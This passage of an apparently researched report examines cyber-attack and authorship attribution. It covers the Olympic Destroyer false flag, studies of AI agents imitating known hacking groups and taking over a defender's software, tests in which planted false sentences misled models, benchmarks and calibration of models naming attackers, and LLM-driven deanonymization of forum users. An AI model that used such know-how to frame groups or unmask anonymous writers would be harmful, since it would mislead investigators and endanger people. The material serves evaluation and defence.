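Kaspersky has given two versions of how far the forgery fooled its staff. In one, the researchers reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. In the technical report, the match "felt like a false flag from the beginning", and the firm avoided linking the attack to anyone. Talos complained that many others had been quick to blame particular groups on weak evidence. Recorded Future, another security firm, didn't name a culprit. It noted that small overlaps in the code led to many unrelated groups, which could be a sign of a false flag.

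Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't reveal who had planted it. The resemblance to NotPetya turned out to be a good lead, since US intelligence tied both attacks to Russia's GRU. But Talos suspected that the attackers had added some of the traces connected with NotPetya to mislead analysts. Nobody could reliably tell from the public clues alone which one to believe.

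The possibility of a false flag limits the strength of even a perfect match as evidence. Suppose Lazarus would always leave the hidden record, and no one else could produce it by accident. If there is a 1-in-20 chance that another attacker would plant it, the likelihood ratio is 20 rather than infinite, which raises a starting probability of 30% to about 90%. Checking the record against the program was therefore more useful than finding further matches that the same forger could have planted.

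The attackers in the Olympics hack made malware an unreliable guide to their identity, but other kinds of evidence still led to them. The Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk therefore went too far when he told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible", as quoted in Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*.

### AI agents that imitate known groups

Forging the hidden record took some skill. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI agents could now imitate a group's working methods with much less effort. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a common term for skilled and well-resourced attackers.

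Researchers gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the public ATT&CK profiles of five hacking groups: Lazarus, Sandworm, two other Russian groups and a Chinese one. The agents attacked two isolated practice networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. In each run, another AI agent defended the network, using one of two models. The researchers tested every combination of group, network and defending model once, for a total of 20 runs.

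The researchers recorded how far the attacking agents got, how quickly the defender noticed them and which techniques they used. To measure how good the imitation was, the researchers calculated what share of those techniques appeared in the imitated group's official profile. For APT29, one of the Russian groups, 33 of 41 techniques matched, or 80%. The share was lowest for Lazarus, at 55%. These figures come from the company network, where every attack succeeded to some degree. On the other network the defences mostly held, and the agents had little chance to do anything distinctive.

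All 20 runs began with the same few techniques, whichever group the agent was imitating. Differences appeared only in attacks that got further. In eight of the ten company runs, the agent also took over the same piece of the defender's software, although none of the profiles called for it.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model could pass for a known group, which would make false flags "trivially accessible" and undermine attribution based on TTPs. Their results support only a weaker conclusion, because a match of 55–80% doesn't show that an imitation resembles its target more than other groups. Many groups use the same common techniques. The researchers would need to compare the Lazarus imitation with all five profiles and with an agent that wasn't imitating anyone. If it matched APT29's profile as well as Lazarus's, its techniques couldn't show which of the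 two groups was responsible.

The paper argues both that the imitations were good enough to fool people and that the agents' traces were "too generic" to tell groups apart. Generic traces help an attacker hide, but they don't make an innocent group look guilty. To frame Lazarus, an attacker needs something distinctive, like the record in Olympic Destroyer.

The main experiment also didn't test whether human analysts could identify the attackers. The agents didn't use custom malware or try to remove their traces, two things analysts often rely on to identify a group. All the attacks used one model and, in the main runs, one set of supporting software, which came from the company that employs most of the researchers. An early test with different software reproduced distinctive patterns for only two of the five groups. Newer models might imitate groups better, but this study can't show how much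 better.

In the hospital case, successful imitation would have the same effect as a leaked loader. It would make group B or someone else more likely to leave traces like group A's, and so lower the probability that group A was responsible.

### A simulation in which attackers looked alike

Comparing many attacks might identify the group behind them even if one attack alone is ambiguous. Weinberg tested this idea with simulated data in *ARCANE* (2026). In the simulation, defenders hide trackers in files. When a thief opens a stolen file, the tracker reports details such as the computer's internet address, time zone, language and software.

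Weinberg created eight groups based loosely on published profiles of real ones and gave each twelve campaigns. The system summarised each campaign in 24 measurements, compared it with earlier campaigns and updated a probability for each group. The groups were hard to separate because two campaigns by the same group had an average similarity of 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical, while two by different groups had an average of 0.80.

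With eight equally likely suspects, each starts at a probability of 0.125. The system's monthly average confidence in its answer stayed around 0.15 to 0.20, far below the 0.85 that Weinberg required for a firm attribution. It named the right group 30.7% of the time. A simpler method, which compared each campaign with an average profile of each group, was right 43.2% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance.

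Weinberg argues that the low confidence reflects a real limit, because skilled attackers take the same precautions and so come to look alike. Weinberg's simulation can't establish this, because Weinberg chose how often each invented group hides its address, changes its tools and moves to new servers. Any resemblance between the groups may come from those choices rather than from how real attackers behave.

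The formula also keeps confidence low. Even if a campaign perfectly matches one group and doesn't resemble the other seven at all, one round of Weinberg's updating from equal probabilities raises the matching group only to about 21%. That makes a result of 15% to 20% much less surprising, though further rounds could raise the probability more. The system was also right about twice as often as its stated confidence implied, so its data contained more information than the probabilities conveyed.

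Weinberg left out the choice of victims, detailed working hours and links between servers, and suggests adding them. In *CLOUDBURST* (Weinberg, 2026), a second simulation with different trackers and ten suspects, the highest probability for any suspect was about 0.52. The highest probability a suspect can reach therefore depends on which evidence the simulation includes. Both simulations assumed that the culprit was on the list, so real cases could be harder in that respect.

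In *ARCANE*, accuracy also barely changed when the invented attackers tried harder to disguise themselves. The system was usually wrong anyway, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Weinberg takes the result as good news for defenders, but it doesn't show that disguises are harmless, and the forged record in Olympic Destroyer is a good reason to think they aren't.

Linking attacks to each other can be easier than naming the attacker. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the same adversary attacks several AI agents at different times. The researchers' method compared the wording of the attackers' instructions and the order in which the agents used their tools. Given one pair of attacks from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, it would score the related pair higher about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some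 signal remained when the attackers rephrased their instructions, but the researchers didn't test attackers who could see the scores and adapt. Like Mandiant's "UNC" labels, such links can help defenders even if nobody knows who the attacker is.

### What the published reports cover

An assistant that has only published reports depends on how much those reports cover and whether they are independent. Suarez-Roman and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of publishers, most of them security firms, by dividing the number of items both reported by the number that either reported. If two firms each report ten items about an attacker and two of those items are the same, they have reported 18 different items, and the overlap is 2 / 18, or 11%.

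The average overlap between all pairs of publishers was only 1.3%, but it was 23.4% among the 30 that published most. For each of the hundred attackers who appeared most often, even the publisher with the best coverage typically had less than 30% of what all the publishers together reported about that attacker, and nearly complete coverage required more than fourteen publishers.

Given these figures, an assistant should be cautious about drawing conclusions from what it hasn't found. If one firm's reports show no sign that anyone but group A uses the loader, another firm may well have seen group B use it. The analyst's figure of 0.1 for other attackers is therefore hard to defend unless she has searched widely.

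*CTIFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for organising reports on attackers, points out that the firms' different labels for one attacker also make related reports hard to connect. The same problem weakens the overlap study. Suarez-Roman and colleagues treated different names as different attackers, so they counted no overlap when two firms described the same group under different names. They acknowledge that better matching of names could invalidate some of their findings, particularly those on how much each publisher covers.

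*The CTI Echo Chamber* measures overlap between publishers' reports, not copying. Low overlap in the details doesn't prove that two attributions are independent, because a firm could take the culprit's name from a rival's report and add its own technical findings. Some pairs of large publishers overlapped by more than 75%. The researchers think this is probably because the publishers could see the same attacks, but copying could produce the same figure. The assistant therefore has to trace each accusation back to its evidence.

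The researchers also found that the language model sometimes added facts from elsewhere when it summarised a report. In one case it gave an attacker's motive as financial gain, apparently based on the group's reputation, although the report gave no motive. The researchers counted such additions as errors even when they were true. An assistant that adds a culprit's name in this way falsely presents its own inference as the report's attribution.

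### What governments know that outsiders don't

Governments can sometimes identify attackers when the public evidence isn't enough. In February 2018, while security firms were still arguing over Olympic Destroyer, two unnamed US officials said that the GRU was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses as a disguise. According to Press Herald (2018), an intelligence report that month found that the GRU had gained access to as many as 300 computers connected with the Games.

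The official accusations came much later, in October 2020. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed the GRU, and The Independent quoted officials as saying the agency had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. That month a US grand jury charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks, including the one on the Games, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020).

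As in the Sony case, the accusers had evidence that outsiders couldn't examine. In March 2018 an assistant could have said that the published clues conflicted, that Kaspersky had shown one was forged, and that unnamed US officials blamed the GRU.

Bayes' rule can show roughly how much an official accusation should count. Suppose a government would publicly accuse group A in 1 of every 10 hospital attacks that A carried out, and in 1 of every 200 that A didn't carry out. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the analyst's probability that A was responsible from 72% to 98%. It should count for less if the government relied on the same loader, since the analyst has already used that clue.

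With the same figures, government silence lowers the probability that group A is guilty only from 72% to 70%, because governments usually say nothing even when the group is guilty. An assistant shouldn't treat the lack of an accusation as a sign that group A is innocent or that investigators are baffled.

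## How accurately models name attackers, and whether they know when they are wrong

A model can have all the public evidence about an attack and still name the wrong attacker. To measure how often this happens, researchers remove the attackers' names from reports on already attributed attacks and ask models to supply them.

### Naming the group behind an anonymised report

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of this kind, with 100 cases built from public reports by security firms and blogs. GPT-5 rewrote each report as a list of what the attackers did, replacing the group's name with "they". Human reviewers then looked for remaining giveaways, such as a reference to "the Russian GRU hacking group". In one case, the attackers controlled their malware through Google Sheets and Google Drive, spread it from free web hosting and used programs called VOLDEMORT, DUSTTRAP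 and TOUGHPROGRESS. The expected answer is APT41, a Chinese group.

GPT-5 gave the expected name in 39% of cases, GPT-4o in 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 15%. All four did far better than random guessing among hundreds of known groups. But GPT-5 also answered 92% of multiple-choice questions about cyber threats correctly, so a high score on such questions doesn't mean a model will usually give the expected name.

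A hundred cases are too few to rank the leading models. A score of 39% is consistent with a true rate from about 29% to 49%, so GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o may be due to chance. Both models scored 30% on the smaller set of cases that Alam and colleagues made public.

The test replaced an earlier one whose results are even older. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page lists five models, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, answered 62% of all questions correctly. That figure is a poor measure of attribution ability, because most parts of *CTIBench* test other skills, such as judging how severe a software flaw is.

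### What newer models' scores depend on

These scores are now out of date. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on both *CTIBench* and *AthenaBench* to see how much the scoring rules affect the results. *CTIBench* has a strict rule that accepts only the expected name and a lenient one that also accepts aliases and related groups, such as "Fancy Bear" for APT28. *AthenaBench* marks each answer simply as right or wrong. One model's attribution scores differed by 70 points under these rules, and the median gap was 33.5 points.

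The two tests also ranked the ten models differently. Berriche and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.24. This means that only about 28 of the 45 possible pairs of models came out in the same order on both tests. Someone who chose a model for its attribution score on one test might have chosen differently based on the other.

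Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. GPT-5 scored 39% on *AthenaBench*, but in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) it scored 89% at linking activity to a threat actor and 71% at attributing campaigns. Meng, Tang and colleagues rewrote questions from several existing tests as practical scenarios, which may have contained more or fewer clues. None of the three figures measures GPT-5's accuracy at attribution in general.

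Today's models probably do better than the ones tested. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, models that were good at one of 23 security tasks were usually good at the others, so progress on other tasks has probably improved attribution too. The size of the improvement is unknown because the newest models in these naming tests are already some months old.

### Remembering a report or working out the answer

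A model trained on text about TOUGHPROGRESS can answer "APT41" without weighing any evidence. Removing the group's name from a report doesn't prevent this if the malware names remain. Alam and colleagues blamed the low scores on limited reasoning, but their test can't distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that wasn't trained on the original report. It also can't show whether a correct answer came from reasoning.

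Human analysts also rely on memory when they recognise a program from an earlier attack. Memory helps less with a new case such as the hospital breach, where nobody has published an answer. Researchers could separate memory from reasoning by replacing malware names with neutral labels, or by testing models on attacks that became public only after their training data ended. If a model's accuracy fell sharply, it had probably been relying on memory.

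Without distinctive names, though, some cases may have no answer. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) looked for groups with at least one technique that no other group was known to use. Public databases contained such a technique for only 6.4% of groups, and adding techniques listed in threat reports raised the share to 14.7%. A combination of common techniques may still identify a group. But if a case describes only common behaviour, a model's answer may be wrong because the evidence is insufficient, rather than because of a fault in the model.

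*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from a single attack, a Russian operation against the Ukrainian government in January 2022. The researchers gave ChatGPT technical details of the attack. The traces overlapped with Sandworm's, but ChatGPT pointed more strongly to Ember Bear, the group that other reports had identified, after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) or gave it further intelligence. They conclude that AI with proper fine-tuning can solve "the attribution challenge". One attack can't support that conclusion, especially since the researchers knew the accepted answer when they decided what to add, an advantage that nobody investigating the hospital breach has.

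### How models go wrong

Meng and colleagues sorted models' failures into three families, with people deciding the cases where several AI judges disagreed. The counts cover every stage of threat analysis, including choosing defences, and one case can show several kinds of failure.

General-purpose models had trouble with conflicting sources in 36% of cases. In one example, an AI agent linked the same incident to two groups, TA577 and TA551, because its sources disagreed. Models also struggled in 34% of cases with threats unlike those they had learned about. In another, the agent recommended defences against a tool that the attackers had already replaced.

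The third family, misleading associations, accounts for 20%. The agent attributed suspicious traffic on a financial network to QakBot malware because the technical traces looked similar, but the traffic came from a different program, IcedID. A model could make the same mistake with the hospital's loader.

Meng and colleagues found that filtering the material a model retrieves and constraining its reasoning reduced such failures, which is some evidence that the material contributed to them. Even so, GPT-5 was only moderately good at spotting false flags, with an F1 score of 0.68. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.

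### Who decides the right answer

All these tests count an answer as correct if it matches a published attribution, usually a security firm's. If the firm was wrong, a model gets the point only by repeating the firm's mistake. Suppose 10 of the 100 labels in *AthenaBench* were wrong. GPT-5's true accuracy could then be anywhere from 29%, if it had matched all ten wrong labels, to 49%, if it had named the real attacker in all ten cases.

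Nobody knows how many attribution labels are wrong. Berriche and colleagues used an automated search to check 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong for 238 of them (24%). They had picked out suspicious questions from several benchmarks, so the overall error rate should be much lower. Most of the questions could be checked against an authoritative source, such as a catalogue of software flaws, but the only source for an attribution may be the firm that made it.

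Aliases cause further errors. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found 4,241 different names for attackers in their collection of reports and could reduce them only to 2,722, even after checking five published lists of aliases. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, measured what share of the group names that models found in reports were right. For one model, counting known aliases as correct raised that share from 39% to 57% without any change in its answers.

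### Measuring whether a model knows when it is wrong

A model that is right 39% of the time could still be useful if it gave its correct answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Researchers check this by comparing the probability it gave each answer with whether that answer was correct. They often call that probability the model's "confidence", but intelligence analysts use the word to describe the quality of the evidence.

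The commonest measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into bands by probability, find the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |share right − average probability|

The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the average, over all answers, of

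(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

Suppose four models each name a culprit in the same ten cases, and each gets six right, three in the first five cases and three in the last five.

| Probabilities the model gives | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in the first five cases, 60% in the last five | 0.15 | 0.285 |
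| 30% in the first five cases, 60% in the last five | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% in every case | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% for the six right answers, 0% for the four wrong ones | 0 | 0 |

For half the cases in the top row, the model's stated confidence is 90% but it is right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3. The other half has no gap, so the average gap is 0.15. For the Brier score, an answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

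The first model is overconfident and the second is underconfident, but both measures give them the same score. Calibration error alone therefore can't show whether a model is overconfident. It also can't distinguish the last two models, although the Brier score can. Of those two, only the last model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### What GPT-4o's probabilities were worth

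Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports covering 86 groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies used sentences and paragraphs. In one task, the models had to extract facts from a report, including the name of the group behind the attack. In the other, they received a group's name and description and had to recall facts such as its country.

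The models extracted the right group name from reports 87–89% of the time. This is much easier than attribution, because the name is usually in the report. But an assistant needs this skill for relayed attribution, since a report on one group often mentions others.

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because they couldn't get the necessary probabilities from the other two models. They repeated the measurement after adding worked examples to the prompt and again after fine-tuning.

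| GPT-4o's task | Calibration error with no examples | With examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the group's name | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Recalling its country | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Recalling its type, such as criminal or state | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Recalling its goals | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The examples and the fine-tuning mostly made calibration worse. Fine-tuning also cut GPT-4o's accuracy at extracting names, from 87% to 68%. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on threat reports will make its probabilities more reliable.

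An average error of 0.19 would matter in the hospital case. If the assistant's 72% for group A were off by that much, the true figure could be 53% or 91%. At 53%, naming the group is worthwhile only if a wrong name does at most slightly more harm than a right one does good. At 91%, it is worthwhile even if the harm is about ten times as great as the good.

The calibration errors alone don't establish the paper's claim that the models are overconfident. Language models produce text in small pieces and assign each piece a probability. Mezzi and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the pieces in each answer, and the result isn't a probability that GPT-4o would state to a user. A long name has more pieces, so its product tends to be lower even if the model is equally sure of it.

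### Which signs of confidence help

In October 2026, Qian returned to the same collection of reports with newer models and asked them to list the groups, software flaws and attack techniques in each report and to state, from 0 to 100, how sure they were. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, were cheap, and the third, GPT-6.1-Sol, was a flagship model included for comparison. The cheap models were badly overconfident. Their average ratings ranged from 80 to the low 90s or higher, but only 5–32% of their items were right, depending on the model and the kind of item. GPT-6.1-Sol's calibration error was no better, at 0.63 to 0.94.

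Strict marking explains part of the gap. The answer key lists only the main group, flaws and techniques in each attack, while the models tended to list everything the report mentioned. Background mentions made up about 66% of the wrong items, and another 20% were relevant items that the key left out. Only about 1% had no support in the text. An assistant that treats a background mention as a finding might say that a report attributes the attack to group B when the report only compares the attackers with group B.

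Qian then ranked each model's answers by three possible signs of reliability: the model's own rating, how often the model repeated the answer in five further attempts, and how often the name appeared in the report. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of correct group names rose when Qian kept only the top 30% of each ranking.

| Used to rank the names | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
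|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating | +4.2 | +31.9 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | +17.9 | +22.5 |
| Number of mentions in the report | +36.7 | +34.0 |

A count of mentions beat both models' own ratings, but it wouldn't help identify the hospital's attackers because no report names them. Repeated answers were a more reliable guide than DeepSeek's rating, but they could fail badly. In one ranking, 11 of the first 13 group names were wrong.

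In another experiment, Qian added a false sentence to each of 45 reports that blamed the attack on a different organisation. DeepSeek accepted the false accusation in 33 reports and GLM in 43, usually with high confidence. Asking the model again gives little protection, because it reads the same false sentence every time. Qian concludes that a model's confidence may be used to decide which answers to review first, but never to decide whether they are true.

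A model asked to extract what a report says has done its job when it repeats a planted sentence. The experiment is better evidence about the ratings, which track how clearly a text supports an answer, even if the text is false. Qian didn't run this experiment on GPT-6.1-Sol, and no part of the study scored models on attributing an attack from evidence.

Qian reviews research from 2022 to 2024 that found similar results in other subjects. Language models' stated probabilities were often badly calibrated, but agreement among repeated answers gave some indication of whether they were correct. Those studies used older models, and calibration can change with each round of training, so developers need to measure it again for every new model.

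### Testing hypotheses outside the model

If a model's own probabilities are unreliable, a system can rely on them less. *Adversary Brains* (Evron, 2026) proposes a system that turns what is known about an attacker into an explicit hypothesis, such as "these three actions, in this order, by one user". It weights each part by how rare it is in the defender's ordinary traffic, then compares new activity with thousands of these hypotheses at once. Contradictory evidence counts against a hypothesis, but missing evidence doesn't, because the sensors may have missed it. Activity that fits none of the hypotheses remains unexplained, so the system need not attribute it to the nearest known group.

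Language models write the hypotheses from published reports and help judge the matches, but they must cite the observations that matched. The software caps a model's confidence score at 0.4 unless at least one of those observations is rare, and uses the score only to rank matches. It also keeps claims about who is behind a pattern out of the matching, because the system could otherwise count its own earlier conclusion as evidence.

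Evron tried the idea on simulated data representing 6,000 days of activity on individual computers. A rule that looked for two common actions triggered on all of those days. A rule that required three common actions, in order and by the same user, triggered on five. The result illustrates why a combination of ordinary actions can be informative, but Evron didn't measure how well the system would detect real attackers.

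The design also allows for groups that have no usable pattern. RansomHub rents its ransomware to many criminals, and Evron argues that a profile built from the public reports would match thousands of unrelated attacks.

### Cases that nobody can solve

Every case in *AthenaBench* has a named group as its answer, so a model gets no credit for answering that the evidence doesn't show who did it. As far as their published designs show, none of the language-model tests above includes attacks whose right answer is "cannot be determined" or gives credit for declining to answer, so they favour guessing, as many general benchmarks do.

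Penalizing wrong names would change the results. If GPT-5's other 61 answers on *AthenaBench* were all wrong names, its total would be −22 with a penalty equal to the credit for a right name, and −205 with a penalty four times as large. A model that declined every case would score 0, which is higher than either total.

More realistic tasks don't automatically fix this. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that analysts almost never identify an attacker from a list of options. They worked with Microsoft's threat analysts and had experts grade attacker profiles that models wrote from 412 articles. The experts judged relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and use of sources, but no criterion directly rewards a model for saying that an attribution is doubtful.

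Researchers have tested abstention in programs that attribute malware to groups, which are not language models. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) trained two classifiers for each known group, each of which decides whether a file belongs to that group. The system runs the classifiers in order of reliability and reports the group of the first one that matches the file. If none matches, it abstains. Compared with a classifier that always chose a group, this system made 52% fewer wrong attributions and only 3% fewer right ones.

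In the hardest test, 87% of the files came from 60 groups that the system had never seen. It abstained on 94% of those files, and its precision on files from known groups was 92%. Both figures are impressive, but so many files came from unseen groups that a large share of the names it gave would still be wrong. Out of 1,000 files, 870 would come from unseen groups, and the system would wrongly name a culprit for about 52 of them. Even if it correctly named the group for all of the other 130, about 29% of the names it gave would be wrong.

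Nobody has published a comparable figure for language models in the tests described here, so it is unknown how often they name a group when no one could know the answer, or whether they leave enough probability for "someone else". Researchers could find out by revealing the evidence in solved cases in stages, starting with a single common tool, and asking for probabilities at each one. A good model would start with a large probability on "someone else" and shift it towards the right group as better evidence arrived. Its probabilities wouldn't change when the researchers added a second report that merely copied the first. Some of the culprits should be groups that became known only after the model was trained, so that it couldn't succeed just by choosing from names it remembered.

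A developer with results from such a test could say how often the assistant was right when it gave an estimate of about 70%. Without those results, a user who reads "72%" for group A can't tell how often similar estimates have been right.

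## Who wrote a text, and whether a text or picture was made by AI

Few cyber attacks have a confirmed culprit, but millions of texts have known authors, so researchers can test a method of identifying writers before anyone relies on it. The best-established method is stylometry, which follows the same logic as the analyst's estimate for the hospital. That estimate depended on a tool that group A used more often than other attackers did.

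### How stylometry works

An investigator first counts common words such as "the", "of" and "upon" in the disputed text. People use these words whatever they are writing about and seldom choose them deliberately, so the counts depend more on the writer than on the subject. She then counts the same words in texts that each candidate certainly wrote. These texts should be similar in kind to the disputed one, because a person may write emails and essays differently.

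To compare the counts, many researchers use a measure called Burrows's Delta. For each word, they take the difference between the two texts' rates and divide it by how much that word's rate typically varies. If "upon" appears three times per thousand words in one text and once in the other, and its rate typically varies by two, the word contributes 1. The average across all the words is the distance between the texts, and the candidate with the smallest distance is the best match.

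Some candidate will always be the best match, even when the true author isn't on the list. To test for this, the investigator can add "impostors", writers of similar texts who can't have written the disputed one, and repeat the comparison many times with different random selections of words. A candidate who beats the impostors almost every time is probably the author, but if the impostors often win, the author is probably someone else. More simply, the investigator can set a minimum score and name nobody who falls below it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) sets that minimum using a small, separate set of texts.

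### The Federalist Papers and Robert Galbraith

*The Federalist Papers* are 85 essays, published in 1787 and 1788 under the pen name Publius, that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison later both claimed to have written the same twelve. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace, who published their study of the dispute in 1964, therefore had only two candidates to consider.

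Average sentence length didn't distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since it was about 35 words for both. But Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison only about 0.2 times. In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton should use it about six times and Madison 0.4 times. If each use is independent, the chance of an essay with no "upon" at all is 0.25% for Hamilton and 67% for Madison, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 270 in Madison's favour. Mosteller and Wallace used a more cautious formula, because a writer who has just used a word is more likely to use it again. They combined the evidence from 30 words and concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve essays.

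A short text has far fewer words to count. Suppose the hospital's attackers left a 150-word ransom note, and two suspects differed in their use of "upon" as much as Hamilton and Madison did. If the note didn't contain "upon", the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5 in favor of the suspect who uses the word less. The attackers could also have had a language model write the note, which would remove most of their writing habits from it.

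Stylometry played a smaller part in identifying who wrote *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a 2013 crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. The *Sunday Times* received an anonymous tip that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling. Its reporters noticed that the two shared an agent and a publisher, and asked two academics to examine the text. One of them, Patrick Juola, compared the novel with one by Rowling and with books by three other British crime writers. He looked at common words, word lengths, pairs of neighbouring words and short strings of letters. Only Rowling came first or second on every test.

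That result couldn't rule out a fifth writer whom Juola hadn't tested. It made the tip believable enough for the newspaper to ask Rowling, and she confirmed it. An assistant with the same stylistic evidence could have said the style was consistent with Rowling's. It would have needed the tip, the shared agent or her own answer to say much more.

### How well language models identify writers

A language model can attempt the same task without counting anything. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open models by giving them a text and a list of candidates' labels, with no samples of anyone's writing. The best model, a version of Gemma, was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates, where random guessing would score 33.3%, and 8.0% with fifteen, where guessing would score 6.7%. With ten texts per author, that is 13 right answers out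 of 30 and 12 out of 150, so Gemma may have done little better than guessing.

Models identify authors far more accurately when they have samples to compare. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method that used the model Llama 3 70B to estimate how probable a disputed text was, given one sample of a candidate's writing. In tests on film reviews and blogs, it picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time. A second method compared samples of computer code in a series of knockout rounds and identified the right programmer among hundreds of candidates about two-thirds of the time. Models are least accurate when a user asks "Who wrote this?" without supplying samples, unless the text itself reveals the writer.

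Anonymous writers often reveal enough about themselves to be identified. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied how well models can use those facts. They summarised what people had posted about their work, interests and lives, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. Running the agent cost between one and four dollars per person. In larger tests without web search, a model matched accounts against a fixed list.

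| Task | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the real name of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum | Anyone on the web | 226 right, 25 wrong, almost all the rest abstentions |
| Identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews | Anyone on the web | 9 right, 2 wrong, 22 refusals or abstentions |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 45% found, when 99% of the names given must be right |
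| Match film fans' posts in different Reddit forums | 9,781 accounts | 2.8% found, under the same condition |

An older technique that compared lists of attributes found only 0.1% of the LinkedIn users under that condition. The size of the list affected the model's results surprisingly little. When the researchers required 90% of names to be right, the share found fell from 68% to 55% as the list grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

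The Hacker News figures probably overstate how easily a model could identify someone who is trying to hide. To know the right answers, the researchers had to choose users who had publicly linked their own accounts, and such people may be careless about anonymity. The interviews are more realistic, but people had to judge whether each match was correct, so the nine successes are less certain.

The agent kept its error rate fairly low by abstaining, and 90% of the names it gave were right. That is still too few when a wrong name does nineteen times as much harm as a right one does good. Under the scoring rule for naming, the agent would gain 226 points for its 226 correct names and lose 475 for its 25 wrong ones.

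### When the writer isn't on the list

In the LinkedIn and film tests, every person had a matching account on the list. Real searches offer no such assurance. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of names that will be right when some people are missing:

share right = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who are on the list. T is the share of those people whom the system names correctly, and W is the share whom it confuses with someone else. F is the share of people not on the list for whom it names anyone. For example, suppose T is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%.

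| People who are on the list (π) | Names that are right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |

The system is equally good in every row. Its answers become less reliable because more of the people it searches for have no match.

Based on a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 were on the list, their method could find 9% of those who were, with 90% of its answers right. To do that, it would have to name someone wrongly for only about one in a million people not on the list. The experiment included just 5,000 such people. A system that made no mistakes on them might still have a true error rate of one in 10,000, and then only about 8% of its answers would be right. The estimate is therefore much less reliable than the results for people who were on the list.

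The same difficulty arises when the writer is a machine. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten leading language models write whole books, averaging 49,000 words, and tested methods of identifying which model wrote each one. The performance of existing methods fell by as much as 70% on books by previously unseen models. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a method that covers only last year's models will often be used on text from a model it doesn't cover.

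### When the right name does harm

Rowling said that publishing as Galbraith had been a "liberating experience", which ended when the newspaper correctly identified her. She suffered little other harm. Lermen and colleagues list people who have more to lose, including activists, whistleblowers and survivors of abuse. A correct answer could help a violent former partner find a woman who blogs under another name.

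The scoring rule for naming gave a right name 1 point, which assumes that finding the right person does good overall. For an anonymous writer, it needs another term. If exposure does the writer harm h, measured on the same scale, the average score for naming is

p(1 − h) − (1 − p)c

where p is the probability that the name is right and c is the cost of a wrong one. When h is greater than 1, the score is negative even if p is 100%. Better evidence doesn't help in such a case, because greater accuracy only makes the harm more certain. For Hamilton and Madison h is zero, and an assistant can discuss the evidence as freely as it likes.

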